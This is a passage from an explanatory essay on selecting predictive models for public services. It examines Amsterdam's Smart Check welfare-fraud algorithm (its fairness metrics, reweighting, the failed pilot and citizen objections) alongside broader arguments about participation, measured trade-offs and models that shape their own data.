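All of these rules require deciding who votes and how much each vote counts, and the vote itself can't settle that. In the example, ten caseworkers counted as much as the advocates for 10,000 tenants. If the advocates had two votes, E would beat A and tie with C, so the cycle would disappear. If each person had one vote, tenants could outvote everyone else, and the northern majority among them could outvote the south.

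Institutions often avoid the question by consulting people without giving them a vote. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 80 participatory AI projects in which only 10 per cent involved stakeholders in designing or specifying the system, for example by choosing models or features. They warn of co-optation, in which an organisation acknowledges people's input but gives it minimal influence. Vineis and colleagues call this danger "participation washing". They cite Maas and Inglés, who argue that affected people need power over how a system is monitored, changed and audited after launch, and that taking part in its design is not enough.

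This criticism applies especially to surveys of priorities. A survey can reach hundreds of people cheaply, but the organisation running it writes the questions, chooses the measures and decides what to do with the answers. Participants can't propose a different use of the money or come back when the model changes. Face-to-face meetings allow both, but they favour people with free time and confidence, and managers usually arrive with an analyst to explain the tables. Paying tenants for their time and giving their advocates their own analyst would reduce the imbalance and would cost little compared with the programme.

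An institution can also check whether consultation has had any effect. Before the decision, each group names its preferred model and its minimum standards, and the institution publishes them with the final choice and the reasons for it. One decision proves little, since not every group can get the model it prefers. But if the managers' favourite wins at every review for several years, and the advocates' standards never exclude a model the managers wanted, then the advocates have been consulted without influencing the decisions.

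## What can a choice among models leave out?

Officials who compare trained models see only what analysts measured on the people in their data. The comparison can miss how a model behaves with people outside that data, how staff will use it and how its use will change later data. It can also leave out the option of using no model. When Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications, the city chose a readable design and a measure of equity, tested its caseworkers for bias and consulted benefit recipients. It still abandoned the model after a pilot of a few months.

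### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each application for welfare benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit them at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review.

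According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. One city document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people kept out of debt collection.

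The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type designed to show how each feature affects a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

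### One model, four measures of fairness

The city had to decide what equal treatment meant. It chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, the proportion of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

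Lighthouse Reports published these results for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

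Under the 80% rule, which accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, the model passes on the false discovery rate and fails on the other three measures. A city official could truthfully say that flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, even though non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts.

The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, can also conceal a disparity. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group not worth investigating. The published figures imply that about 53 per cent of Dutch people and 40 per cent of others were not worth investigating. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 28 per cent for Dutch people and 37 per cent for others. The difference shrinks when few people in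 either group need investigating. If 95 and 90 per cent were not worth investigating, the same 15 per cent share would give rates of 15.8 and 16.7 per cent.

### Correcting one bias

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do before adopting a model. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

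The analysts then reweighted the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that past investigations had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. A model trained on these cases can learn to treat anything correlated with non-Western nationality as a warning sign, even if nationality is not one of its inputs. Counting each Western applicant with a problem as 1.25 people, and each non-Western one as 0.83, brings both totals to 50. The weights are swapped for applicants without problems. The city applied weights in this direction for nationality and did not try to correct other biases.

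Afterwards the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and full-time parents, already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fell further behind. Lighthouse Reports considers such results unavoidable because reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another when groups truly differ. That claim is stronger than the impossibility results support. They rule out equality on every measure, but bias could still fall on several measures at once, for instance through better data. The result for parents had a simpler cause, which was that the city's bias tests did not cover parenthood, so nobody choosing a model from those tests could have taken it into account.

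Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small. Eight yes-or-no characteristics define 256 groups, so 1,600 applications would average about six per group.

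### The pilot

In internal tests the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city decided to pilot it on real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be, so both biases had reversed. Investigations mostly increased, and the model was hardly any better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

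The city's own account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no simultaneous results to compare. On performance, Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case because it published the data behind its analysis.

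The city's caution about bias seems reasonable. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team wanted another 12 months of testing, but they could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in autumn 2024.

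### Training on people already under suspicion

The training data probably explain the extra investigations. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". The caseworkers' ordinary screening flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so a score learned from past investigations means something different when applied to everyone they screen.

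Suppose that half the training cases were worth investigating, that 7 per cent of new applicants are, and that people of each kind otherwise look the same in both sets. The true odds for a new applicant are then

odds implied by the score × (0.07 ÷ 0.93).

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, or a chance of 9 per cent. To flag only people with a true chance above 56 per cent, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

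Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain. One possibility is that the past investigations mostly concerned people whom staff already suspected. A model trained on those cases would learn to tell justified suspicion from unjustified suspicion, which may be a different task from finding problems among all applicants. The labels also depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted that they were open to interpretation. The analysts seem to have checked the reweighted model on the same applications that had revealed the original bias, so its success there was weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

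Amsterdam adjusted one type of model rather than choosing from a large grid, so the case does not directly test selection among many models. But even a thousand models trained on the same investigations would have shared the same labels and unusual sample, so comparing them would not have revealed either problem. Testing the model on everyone who applied in a given month would have shown that it flagged too many people. To learn whom it missed, staff would also have had to investigate some of the people it did not flag.

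### The objection to having any model

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and people who represent them, objected before the city had any results. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade the members. The city used fewer variables and left out age in response to their comments, but in March 2022 the Council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent.

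The Council had asked the city to stop, but the city carried on. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* later credited the Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but did not mention this request.

The 3 per cent figure does not settle the matter, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, and when problems are rare, a precise model spares more people a needless investigation. But the members and other advocates had wider concerns. Benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, recipients had to document every change in their circumstances, and they felt that the city distrusted them. No fraud model, however accurate or fair, addresses these complaints. De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead look for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied, an option that a grid of fraud models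 can't include.

### When a measured trade-off is not a conflict of values

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) gives a more general account of what a comparison of models can miss. It challenges the assumption that a trade-off between two properties of a model corresponds directly to a conflict between two values. If no model in the Rashomon set meets a given standard of fairness or interpretability, an institution that insists on the standard must accept a less accurate model. Its decisions may or may not be worse as a result, depending on what the measures capture, how staff use the model and what happens afterwards.

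A measure may be a poor stand-in for what the institution cares about. In one American case, a health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but predicted spending on their care instead. Spending was an especially unreliable sign of need for Black patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs £10,000 a year and the other costs £7,000 because that patient has less access to care. A model that ranks them equally is less accurate about spending but more accurate about need, so the trade-off between accuracy and fairness disappears once the health system measures need.

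Fazelpour therefore wants analysts to treat a trade-off as a reason to examine how they defined and measured the outcome before asking anyone to choose a point on the Pareto front. This helps only if a better measure is available. Amsterdam could have investigated a random sample of applicants and had two people judge each case independently, but that would have meant investigating many people whom nobody suspected.

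Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Fazelpour cites research in which people trusted predictions less after learning that they came from a simple decision tree, even though simplicity is supposed to increase trust. In Amsterdam, a readable model let staff see why an application got its score, but this did not address the concerns of the Participation Council, whose members objected to the scoring itself.

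It also matters whether a model makes the same errors as the people who use it. Suppose staff decide 100 yes-or-no cases and get 20 wrong. Model K gets ten wrong, all among the staff's 20. Model L gets 15 wrong, none among the staff's 20. Whenever the model and the staff disagree, a senior colleague reviews the case and gets it right. Ten errors then remain with model K and none with model L, although K is more accurate on its own.

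| | Model's own mistakes | Cases needing a second look | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with Model K | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff with Model L | 15 | 35 | 0 |

Model L is less accurate on its own but leads to better decisions, though it requires 25 more second looks. An institution might similarly accept a less accurate model that staff understand well enough to overrule when they should. It would need to test whether staff do overrule it at those times, since the explanations in the fraud-review experiment described earlier did not significantly reduce losses.

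A system can be unfair even if each of its components is fair, and components that are unfair in opposite directions can offset each other. Amsterdam's first model was biased against men and non-Dutch people, while its caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch people. Using both might have been fairer than using either alone, but nobody seems to have tested that.

Fazelpour's remaining reason is that gains and losses change over time. A lender can narrow a racial gap in approvals by lending to people who are unlikely to repay. If they default, their credit scores fall and the gap may widen again, so the loss of accuracy harms the people it was meant to help. An early loss can also lead to a later gain. A more accurate update can make new mistakes that staff don't expect, so a less accurate one that behaves as they expect sometimes leads to better decisions. Similarly, research on workplace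 teams found that moving towards demographic parity can lower performance in very uniform teams but raise it in teams that are already fairly mixed.

These examples show that a measured trade-off need not be a conflict of values, but they don't show how often it is one. Fazelpour accepts that some conflicts are real and points to others that a table of models would not show. Wider participation can improve decisions but also delay them. Exact definitions make trade-offs visible, but a vague standard such as "good applicant" sometimes lets people who disagree accept the same procedure and leaves room for discretion.

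Scarcity also limits the argument. Better records might let the city in the eviction example train a model that beats both Model 1 and Model 2. The city would still have only 200 places for 1,000 tenants in need, and each place given to a southern tenant is one that a northern tenant doesn't get.

Fazelpour also criticises a division of labour in which technical staff map the Pareto front and others choose a point on it, because the people who choose have no say in the decisions that shaped the front. This criticism applies less to De Unánue and Sobrino, because they let stakeholders choose the objectives as well as the model. It applies fully to an institution that shows its stakeholders a finished table of models and asks them to pick one.

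### Models that change their own data

A model that guides decisions also changes the outcomes that analysts later use to judge it. Suppose the city adopts Model 1, whose list has 120 tenants in need, and each visit has an even chance of preventing an eviction. About 60 of the 120 then lose their homes. The precision calculated from next year's records is therefore 30 per cent instead of 60, and the model looks less accurate because the visits worked.

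Suppose also that Model 2's list would have included 80 of the same tenants in need and 30 others whom nobody visited. About 40 of the 80 and all of the 30 lose their homes, so Model 2's measured precision is 35 per cent. An analyst who repeated last year's comparison would now prefer Model 2 on precision, although it finds fewer tenants in need.

Retraining can make matters worse. Suppose a group of tenants face a 60 per cent risk of eviction without a visit and 30 per cent with one, and the city visits anyone whose predicted risk is above 40 per cent. A model trained before the programme predicts 60 per cent, so the city visits them and 30 per cent lose their homes. The retrained model predicts 30 per cent, so the visits stop and the risk returns to 60 per cent. With a cut-off of 25 per cent, the visits would continue and the prediction would settle at 30 per cent. The model would then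 be performatively stable, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. De Unánue and Sobrino take the term from earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues.

A stable model may not be informative. The prediction of 30 per cent is correct, but it no longer estimates what would happen without the visits, so the city can't use it to judge whether the visits are worth paying for. To find that out, the city has to record which tenants received a visit and compare them with similar tenants who did not, ideally by assigning some of the visits by lot.

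De Unánue and Sobrino regard this feedback as a permanent condition of using models in institutions, and prefer continuous monitoring to seeking stability. One of their examples is a model that predicts which patients will drop out of HIV care. The clinic's efforts to reach those patients become part of the records it uses to train the next model. They add that an audit before launch examines such a system at only one moment.

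Programmes that investigate people record outcomes only for those they investigate. Earlier choices about whom to investigate therefore limit what the next model can learn, as caseworkers' choices did for Amsterdam's first model. Investigating a small random sample of people each year would reduce the problem, but it would put some people under investigation without any reason to suspect them. Amsterdam's pilot was probably too short for this kind of feedback to explain its results.

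### Present practice, no model, and second thoughts

Defenders of selection can reply that their method worked as it should in Amsterdam. The city piloted the model, found no clear improvement on present practice and stopped. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to a process the city had found to be biased. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

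This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a model merely for being biased, since they would have to explain why biased caseworkers are better. One possible reason comes from Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients and feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. A table of precision and disparities omits this, but an agency could add it by recording how many people contest a decision, how many succeed and how long it takes.

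Comparing a model with present practice also requires running both at the same time, which Amsterdam did not do in its pilot. The city could have sent every application to both the model and a caseworker. Investigators could then have checked every application that either one flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing whether the model or the caseworker had flagged an application.

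The option of using no model is less straightforward. De Unánue and Sobrino count inaction as a baseline when that is what the institution does now, but they reject comparing the model with a hypothetical world without it, because nobody can observe that world once the model is in use. But an institution can observe something close to it by leaving a random part of its caseload outside the model. Before launch, using no model is one of the available choices.

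Amsterdam also had several options that didn't involve a model. It could have kept its caseworkers' screening, checked applicants at random or, as the city council member Elisabeth IJmker suggested, spent the money on more staff for personal contact. Doing without a model isn't always gentler on applicants. Until 2007 the department's policy was to visit every one of them at home. The city could not have stopped checking altogether, because national law obliges Dutch cities to act against violations of the welfare rules.

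These options can make a difference only if they are open early. City council members first heard about the pilot in the month it was due to begin, after staff had worked on Smart Check for years.

Adding a row for "no model" would not have answered the Participation Council's objection if every column measured detection or equity. If profiling people who ask for help violates their rights, higher precision can't make up for it. This objection is a minimum requirement, and someone with authority has to accept or reject it before the comparison begins. It can't rest on discrimination alone, though, because Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the Council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. It needs another ground, such as the difficulty of contesting a score or the small number of fraudulent applications.

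The last part of the reply is that institutions can revisit their choice, but they can do this properly only if they decide before launch which results would end the model's use and who can end it. The test also has to be one that a good model could pass. Even if Smart Check had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 80 of 800 women, a 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates would have run from about 0.75 to 1.34, too wide to show that the model met the 80% rule. To show that, the city would have needed about 2,800 applications, nearly twice as many as it had. A fair comparison would also have put the city's caseworkers through the same test.
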